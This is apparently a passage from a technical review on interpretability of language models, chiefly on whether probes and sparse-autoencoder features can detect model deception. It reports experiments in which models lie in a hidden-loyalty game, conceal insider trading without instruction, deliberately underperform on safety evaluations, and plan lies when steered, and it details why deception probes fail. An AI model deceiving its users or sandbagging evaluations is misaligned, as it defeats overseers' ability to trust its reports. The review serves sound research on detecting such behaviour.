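Newer methods are designed to produce readable descriptions directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. Another, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. The researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then trained them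 together to make the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a fault that nobody had predicted. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A probe could have detected an inference about the user's first language, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

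*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this kind of inference more systematically, using English essays by writers with nine native languages. The model Qwen3-8B had to identify an attribute such as the writer's native language, either from the text itself or from descriptions of four to eight activations recorded while a model read it. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. This suggests that the descriptions reveal information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. But the verbaliser that wrote the descriptions is itself a trained language model, so it may have made some of the inferences.

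The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description might name a specific king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code. For instance, if they used "Tuesday" to indicate that a character is sad, the reconstruction would be good even if the story never mentioned a Tuesday. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes consistently in artificial tasks where the truth was known. The share of wording that the reconstruction depended on exceeded the share that was true by 0.30 to 0.80. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a broader objection,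 that a description may identify an activation without explaining what the model is doing.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a method that needs no separately trained reader. Its "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later:

J = average of ∂(final-layer activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

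word scores = softmax(U · norm(J · x))

J describes how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, on average, over many positions in 1,000 texts. U is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into a score for each token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". After models were trained as assistants, words related to empathy and safety also appeared in their activations while they were still reading the user's message. An auditor could therefore notice a response to the user's feelings without fitting a probe for it.

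The basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The paper also found that most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activations that the lens describes. The chemistry model might use information about people to predict the next sentence of a paper without having learned to produce words such as "jealous" or "mistaken". The lens could then reveal nothing about minds even though a probe or a dictionary feature would.

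## Do models represent deception as a concept?

Language models often contain information that distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones, but there is little evidence that they represent deception as a single concept. Probes that detect one kind of deception often fail on another, and some seem to detect an instruction to lie rather than an intention to mislead.

### The parts of deception

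Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A speaker who deceives someone about a claim takes the claim to be false, wants the hearer to believe it, and acts to bring that about. (A failed attempt isn't deception on this definition, but it would look much the same inside the speaker.)

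Suppose that Noor, the barista, saw her coworker replace the oat milk with almond milk, and a customer asks what is in the pitcher. If she says "oat milk" so that he will buy a drink, she is trying to deceive him. Small changes to the story give cases that are easy to confuse with this one:

| Case | What Noor does | Does she take "it's oat milk" to be false? | Does she want him to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
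| Deceptive lie | Saw the swap and says it's oat milk | Yes | Yes |
| Error | Missed the swap and says it's oat milk | No | Yes |
| Lie without intent to mislead | Says it's oat milk to please her manager, knowing that the customer saw the swap | Yes | No |
| True but misleading statement | Says that she filled the pitcher with oat milk this morning | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play | Plays a dishonest barista in a training exercise | Yes | No |
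| Manipulation | Admits it's almond milk, then flatters him into buying it | Yes | No |

Lying usually means asserting something one doesn't believe. Noor therefore lies when she humours her manager, though she doesn't expect to mislead the customer. She deceives him without lying when she mentions what she put in the pitcher this morning. Manipulation is broader than deception, because flattery or pressure can change what people do without giving them a false belief.

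At best, a probe for truth shows whether a model takes a statement to be true, so it is not a probe for deception. It could distinguish Noor's lie from her honest mistake but not from role-play, and it would miss the true but misleading statement. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, accordingly sets separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

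It is also controversial whether language models have beliefs and intentions. One way to avoid this question is to call an output deceptive whenever it predictably misleads people. But as Williams and colleagues point out, the case for looking inside a model assumes a definition on which deception depends on the model's internal states. Researchers can instead look for states that play the role of beliefs and intentions.

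In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates the problem with a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the system selects its reports for their effect on anyone.

A more informative test compares two false reports: denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which achieves nothing. If a model favours only the denial, the benefit of misleading someone probably contributes to its choice. The aim may still come from the prompt, as when researchers ask a model to play a trader under pressure to make money.

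### Recognising deception, or engaging in it

A model could do any of three things without doing the others. It might recognise that someone in a text is deceiving someone else, represent the deceived person's false belief as something the deceiver brought about, or try to deceive its own user.

For the chemistry model, recognition matters most. Some retraction notices describe fabricated data and others describe honest mistakes, and a model could learn the difference without ever deceiving anyone. An auditor could test for this with descriptions of fraud and error that share as much wording as possible. The probe studies below examine a model's own replies, usually after a prompt that tells it to lie or gives it a reason to, so they don't test recognition.

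To represent a false belief as induced by a speaker, a model has to connect the belief with what the speaker said and why. The milk stories can't test this, because Noor's false belief comes from missing an event. Shkolnikov provides the closest evidence, reporting that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This suggests that the model takes the recipient's knowledge into account, but not that it represents its own statement as the cause of a belief.

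### Training a probe on instructions to lie

Much of the work on deception probes builds on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then insert the same statement as its reply in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, and fit a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received.

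Without the last five tokens, the probe's input stops at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false, so the probe can't rely on the statement's truth. But the model doesn't deceive anyone in these examples. The label records only the instruction, and the examples don't show whether the model would have followed it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe nevertheless worked on more realistic cases, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. These cases included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The model concealed its insider trading without being told to, which suggests that the probe had learned to detect more than a particular prompt.

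However, it also flagged some completely honest replies. Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect departures from plain factual statements. The high scores also don't carry over to every model. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions with Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.518 for deliberate underperformance and averaged 0.689 over ten datasets.

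### When the truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Some truth probes score below chance on models that have learned to deceive. Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples can produce the same result, so a below-chance score alone does not establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Let t be the secret bit and a the answer the game prescribes. Suppose the activations carry both, and compare two probes that combine them with different weights:

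| Listener | t | a | First probe: 2t + a | Second probe: t + 2a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the experimenter fits a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, the probes 2t + a and t + 2a give identical scores, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. In conversations with rivals, 2t + a is higher when the bit is 1, so its AUROC as a truth detector is 1. But t + 2a is higher when the bit is 0, so its AUROC is 0, even though the activations still carry t.

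The true answer and the prescribed answer agree on every training example, so the data can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two answers are always opposites, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. A probe that scores 0.1 for the true answer therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Long and colleagues asked models to judge factual statements under truthful, deceptive or neutral instructions. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions.

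Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, truth probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the truth value was still linearly decodable. These probes can't have computed it from the prescribed answer and the listener's role alone, because that would require combining the two in the same way as s and m in the milk stories, which a weighted sum can't do.

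The mixed training set was about twice as large, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from making the two labels differ. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the number of items in two queues. There, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read the stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in the harder version.

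Testing a probe on new honest examples doesn't show whether it will work when the model is told to deceive. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one of these instructions, a probe fitted on that prompt and a probe fitted on a reference prompt were both 100% accurate on honest trials with allies. On the same set of rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986, where 0.5 is chance.

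A below-chance score alone therefore doesn't show that a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu didn't test whether aliasing explains the low scores in other studies. A model can also play the game perfectly without any idea of what the rival believes, by reversing the bit whenever the prompt contains the word "rival".

### Does the probe detect the instruction or the lie?

A similar ambiguity affects probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. With equal numbers of each, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on this share of examples:

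agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d]

Here h is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d is how often it lies when told to deceive. If h is 0 and d is 1, the two labels are the same.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The best probe for each model distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive on factual questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the right answer anyway. If so, and if it never lied when told to be honest, the instruction would match whether the model lied in only about 80% to 86% of the examples.

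Where the labels disagreed, the probe evidently detected the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention that the instruction produced, rather than whether the model lied. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for examples where the model had lied and 0.999 for those where it had answered correctly. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

A classifier given only the text scored close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.56 (inferred from the published differences). But Kumar recorded the activations at the end of the reply, where they can also encode the system prompt's instruction, so the classifier's low score doesn't show that the probe detected more than that instruction.

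Kumar also asked the models to reply in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a child or a formal academic. In the largest model, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four:

| Average AUROC on the four held-out styles | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.78 | 0.49 |
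| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, but most of the recovery in the second experiment came from changing the layer. That experiment used layer 34 of the largest model instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on plain data already scored 0.92. Varied training data added about 0.06. It may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer while training on it.

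### Different kinds of deception

If models had one general representation of deception, a probe that found it should detect many kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

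They then had Claude write pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs and concealment, along with some controls. On ten datasets of replies that the model had written itself, the results were:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

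The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked each dataset's best probe by its score on that dataset. Still, many of the best matches were plausible. Where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, using instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the probe's AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. For deliberate underperformance, instructions about concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that matching the probe to the type of deception often helps when the type is known in advance.

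Kumar found even larger failures when probes fitted on one dataset were tested on another. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted on instructed lies scored 0.147 on examples in which the model contradicted its own estimated belief, and a probe fitted on those examples scored 0.402 on instructed lies. Fitting the probes at the target dataset's best layer didn't improve the average score.

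Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, because a probe limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This is weak evidence, since an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector, and scored at least 0.998. The low scores show only that the linear probe's direction isn't the one along which activations vary most. The failure of probes to transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction.

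A probe can also fail on a new kind of deception when the activations contain information that would transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe to role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets:

| Test | Probe on full activations | Probe on selected components | Probe fitted on the test's own kind of data |
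|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

On the remaining dataset, about confirming insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874. For the middle column, Yoo and Skapars selected small sets of principal components (about 14 on average for these two tests), then fitted the probe only on role-play data. They chose the components using labelled examples from the target dataset, so an auditor couldn't choose them this way for an unknown kind of deception.

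They therefore also had a language model choose components by describing the role-play examples at each extreme. This raised the score to 0.881 for reports on insider trading but only to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance. Role-play and insider trading evidently share some useful information, but ordinary fitting gave too much weight to features specific to the role-play data. These results don't show that the shared components represent deception, because the researchers didn't alter them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

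### Deception without an instruction

Developers worry more about models that deceive without being told to than about models that deceive on instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contained a fact, and the user asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive by fabrication or omission, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A second language model judged which replies to the incentive-only prompts were deceptive.

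At layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular ones. The similarity expected by chance was 0.011, so the directions are related but far from identical.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way:

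| Fitted on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in replies a model gave under instruction did much worse on spontaneous replies, where they identified only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe's success at identifying instructed omissions is therefore weak evidence that it can identify spontaneous ones.

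The probes for spontaneous deception worked while the model was writing its reply, but just before the reply began, a probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. The probes may therefore have been detecting that the reply contradicted or left out the fact in the system prompt. An honest error could produce the same contradiction, so this result doesn't show that the probes detected an intention to deceive.

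Steering provides evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Adding the instructed-fabrication direction on the prompts without instructions raised the judge's fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of fabricated replies honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. There were few fabrications to test, but the difference is large. The directions might still control whether the model gives accurate information without representing what the user comes to believe as a result.

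Better labels would help, but they are hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Applying the definition of deception to a reply requires knowing what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve, as well as whether the reply is false.

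A deception probe could also miss a model that does harm because it is convinced it is right. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that such a model may have no internal conflict for the probe to detect.

### Features for secrecy and manipulation

Sparse autoencoders provide different evidence, because nobody has to label examples of deception before training them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to several related subjects:

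| Feature's label | Typical text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Influence and manipulation | Advice on getting back on an official's good side |
| Treacherous turns | A company that becomes dominant and then introduces adverts |
| Biding time | Someone waiting years for the right moment to take revenge |
| Secrecy | Black-ops missions and anonymous donations |

These features mostly respond to descriptions of what people do, so they are evidence about recognising deception and related behaviour. They also cover more than deception. An anonymous donor keeps a secret but may not want anyone to believe something false, and good advice on pleasing a boss may be honest.

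When the researchers steered Claude by fixing the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, the model used a scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The same feature can therefore respond to secrecy in a text and make the model secretive. But the value was far outside the normal range, so this doesn't show that Claude uses the feature when it deceives someone without steering.

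In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Without steering, Claude claimed to have done so, although the word was still in its context. The inner-conflict feature was active just before this answer. Fixing that feature at twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

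The experiment shows that changing features can correct an untrue answer. The original answer may not have been deceptive, because Claude may have been playing along with an impossible request or may have had no accurate information about its own memory. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and say they have not shown any of these features to be useful for safety.

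### Features that stay inactive during a lie

If a feature labelled "deception" represented the model's own deception, it should be active when the model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. Each model received a transcript of a game in progress, in which it was the secret leader of the fascist team and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

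The researchers then examined a public dictionary for Google's Gemma. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. The model continued to lie about its team whether they turned these features down or up. The same tool did work on a simple topic, where it could stop the model from mentioning bananas. They call their results preliminary.

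One explanation is that the labels are wrong. Labels describe the text that activates a feature, and text about betrayal is very different from a player's short false claim to be a liberal. A feature for the model's own lies might exist under a different label. Adjusting features one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found.

Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of deception that controls its lies. In the game, it could simply choose the claim that a player in its position would make. In another setting, it might lie by continuing a familiar story or following an instruction, using different computations each time.

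The game complicates both explanations. Players of hidden-loyalty games expect each other to lie, and the model is playing a role that the prompt assigned. The person who wrote the prompt knows which team the model is on, so they aren't misled. A feature that represented deceiving the user could therefore be correctly inactive.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success using the overall pattern of feature activity to separate replies in which a model made an insider trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions". Trading and refusing also produce different text, and making an illegal trade isn't in itself deceptive, so the separation doesn't reveal the missing deception feature.

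A better search would ignore the labels and compare lies with honest answers in several unrelated settings, matching the wording as closely as possible. If the labels are the problem, some of the same features should distinguish lies from honest answers in every setting. If there is no single concept, each setting should have mostly its own features. Luikham's partly shared directions give some reason to expect overlap, but the poor transfer that Kumar and Natarajan and colleagues found suggests it may be small.

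## Why do probes miss knowledge that is present?

A probe can miss knowledge because it reads the wrong activations, tests for the wrong pattern in them, is trained on too few examples, or uses inputs that don't lead the network to compute the concept. Each of these mistakes produces the same low score as a missing concept would. If a false-belief probe scores 52% on the chemistry model, the auditor has to rule out these mistakes before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

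### The wrong layer, token or component

A transformer builds up information layer by layer, so a probe on an early layer may miss a concept that the network computes later. Kwon's probe for what a sender wanted, for example, was much more accurate in later layers. The best layer also depends on the concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Layer 12 was best for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for whether a situation was high-stakes.

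The choice of token can matter just as much. On deception data unlike the training examples, a logistic probe on the last token of the reply had an AUROC of only 0.571. Averaging the probe's scores over the whole reply raised this to 0.722. For sycophancy, the last token worked better, with an AUROC of up to 0.879 on claims about arithmetic, and the probes that averaged over the reply did worst. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word.

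A probe can also miss knowledge when it is trained on the wrong component. Probes on most of Mistral's attention heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, so an auditor who sampled only a few heads would probably have found nothing.

### Averaging away a local signal

Suppose a probe gives each token in a harmful request a score of +5 and every other token −1. If a prompt contains 20 tokens of each kind, the average score is +2. If the same 20-token request appears in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

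Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
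| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Some of these misses may come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using short prompts. Still, averaging the token scores is a poor way to find a short passage in a long document. Taking the highest score finds the passage, but then any harmless token can set off a false alarm.

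Combining activations across a text, for example by averaging them, can also recover information that no single position retains, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three methods on text about environmental, social and governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum along each dimension worked best for social and governance content, so an auditor can't settle on one method in advance.

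### A linear probe on a nonlinear code

A linear probe can fail even at the right token and layer. In the milk stories, for example, a weighted sum can't combine what Noor saw with the content of the statement. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other codes that aren't single directions, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. A weighted sum could pick out Saturday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because no straight line separates them from the other days.

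One way to check for such codes is to fit a linear probe and a small nonlinear one to the same activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of a nonlinear representation. But the gap has at least three possible causes:

- The network stores the property in a nonlinear form.
- The network stores a closely related property in a linear form, and the experimenter's labels divide the cases differently.
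- The nonlinear probe computes the property itself, or memorises the answers.

The Othello network is an example of mismatched labels. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the board but linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the two ways of labelling the discs:

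| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe must combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, the same obstacle as in the milk stories. The chemistry model could likewise encode whether a claim conflicts with the paper it is reading. A linear probe for "the earlier author was wrong" might then fail, because sometimes the paper is wrong instead.

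A flexible probe also reintroduces false positives, because it may learn to compute something that the network does not. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of linear and nonlinear probes for word forms and dictionary forms in several languages. The nonlinear probes were usually no more selective than the linear ones, and often less so, though Turkish was a partial exception. A nonlinear probe is therefore worth adding only with a control task.

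### When steering works but decoders fail

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested how often decoders miss an answer that a model can produce. The study tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks each, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, giving 72 model-task pairs.

For steering, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding the resulting vector often made the model do the task without examples. Nadaf then tried to read the correct answer from the unsteered activations with three decoders:

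| Decoder | Pairs it could read that earlier ones couldn't |
|---|---|
| The model's own output vocabulary | 61 |
| The same, with a learned rescaling at each layer | 1 |
| A nonlinear probe with a control task | 5 |
| None of these | 5 |

The first decoder, called the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. It counts as successful if the right token is among its top ten guesses for more than 10% of examples. The nonlinear probe also had to beat its control by at least five percentage points. (A table in the appendix puts the number of pairs readable from the vocabulary at 56.)

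Steering worked in all five pairs that no decoder could read, with an accuracy of 44% to 90%. The details make this weaker evidence than it seems that probes can miss knowledge that is present.

Three of the five pairs involve naming an object's colour. The answers include only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can contain nearly all of them whatever the object is. The controls for these pairs scored 88% to 99%, which left the real probes little or no room to do better. The control is still necessary, because without it Nadaf would have counted colour as decodable by the nonlinear probe in all six models, where that probe scored 82% to 88%. But when the control scores near the ceiling, a probe's failure to beat it doesn't show whether the information is missing or the test couldn't detect it.

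The other two pairs had only about 17 test words each, with each word tested in eight phrasings. For first letters in the Llama base model, the probe scored 33.1% and the control 30.9%, a difference smaller than the eight answers a single word contributes.

The nonlinear probe also missed information that was easy to read. In the Gemma base model, the output vocabulary gave the right capital for 93% of examples, while the nonlinear probe scored zero. The probe was tested on countries it had not seen in training, so it probably could not have learned most of their capitals as possible answers.

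Successful steering also has a simpler explanation. Nadaf argues that the vectors work like instructions to perform the task, since they don't point towards particular answers. If so, the unsteered model may not have computed the answer, even though it had the knowledge to do so. A better decoder wouldn't help with that, so the auditor would need inputs that make the model use its knowledge.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering worked better for concepts that could be read more clearly through the model's output vocabulary. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This seems to contradict Nadaf, but both results could be right, because Billa's vectors push the model towards one particular answer, whereas Nadaf's make it perform a task.

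Billa also compared decoding through the output vocabulary with a nonlinear probe. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the best score was 28% with the output vocabulary and 100% with the probe. For sequences such as days of the week, the probe reached 91% at layer 5, while decoding through the output vocabulary recovered nothing until layer 18. An ordinary linear probe might still have succeeded, because it learns its own direction instead of using the model's output step.

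### Too strong a penalty on the weights

Training for most probes adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the probe from fitting noise. If λ is too large, the penalty prevents the probe from learning the weights required to detect knowledge that is present.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. One is the concept (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the other is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly. But the second number has the same average in both classes, so it is useful only for cancelling noise. As the penalty on the probe's weights grows, the fitted direction approaches the difference between the class averages, which gives the second number no weight. The noise then remains, and the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.56.

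A heavy penalty doesn't always make a probe worse. Bajwa and Poesio also tested simpler probes that use the difference between class averages directly. On the last token of the deceptive replies, these had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.571 for the logistic probe (λ = 10). The information was evidently present, but the logistic probe's direction worked less well on new data. Trying several penalties is therefore useful, since a null result with one setting may reflect that setting more than what the network represents.

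### Too few or unbalanced examples

Suppose the auditor's probe has a true accuracy of 55%, and chance is 50%. How many test cases would reveal the difference? For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success (its power), the approximate number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]²

The 1.645 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The numerator is about 1.24, and dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives about 620 cases.

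With only 100 cases, the probe needs at least 59 correct answers to pass. A probe that is right 55% of the time will manage this in only about 24% of tests, so the auditor will usually report that it found nothing:

| True accuracy | Chance of detection with 100 cases | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10% | About 3,900 |
| 55% | 24% | About 620 |
| 60% | 62% | About 155 |
| 70% | 99% | About 40 |

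These figures hold only if the cases are independent, so 620 stories from 20 templates would not be enough. For belief probes, the relevant baseline may also be 75%. Distinguishing Zhu and colleagues' 78.3% from 75% would take about 1,000 independent cases.

Unbalanced classes also waste data. When one label is rare, accuracy can hide a weak signal, and the precision of AUROC depends heavily on the number of examples with that label. An AUROC estimated from 50 false-belief cases and 950 others is only about as precise as one estimated from 190 cases split evenly.

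A labeled example may also contain little evidence of the concept. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor whose probe perfectly separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". The same probe on the same model has an AUROC of 0.70 on a corpus where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute. Its AUROC is 0.55, indistinguishable from chance, on 100 sentences with even fewer mentions.

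They derive a formula for the best possible score. If the two classes are far apart whenever there is a clue, and a fraction α of the examples contain one, it reduces to

best AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

The probe can rank a pair correctly if at least one example has a clue. Otherwise, its ranking is random. The best possible AUROC is therefore about 0.76 when 30% of examples have clues and about 0.60 when 10% do, even for a nonlinear probe. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" when the sample is too small to detect a plausible effect.

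### Unfamiliar inputs

Probes often do worse on inputs unlike those used to fit them. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples similar to their training data, but at most 0.706 on role-play scenarios. The honest and deceptive training examples contained the same reply after different instructions, whereas the replies differed in the role-play scenarios.

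The problem is more basic for the chemistry model, which was trained on spectra and reaction tables and may have no useful way to process a story about Sally, a basket and a marble. It might not connect "she" with Sally or keep track of the marble. The probe would then score at chance even if the model could represent a chemist's false belief about a sample.

Two checks would reveal this. The auditor can compare how well the model predicts the next word in the stories and in chemistry papers, and can fit a probe for a plain fact, such as where the marble is now. If that probe also fails, the belief probe's failure is not evidence about beliefs in particular.

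A better approach is to use situations from the model's own subject in which people know different things:

- blind trials and measurements, in which the analyst doesn't know which samples are which
- published comments and replies, in which one group explains what another overlooked
- papers that rely on a result that someone later corrected, paired with papers whose authors knew about the correction
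- retraction notices, for testing concepts of deception

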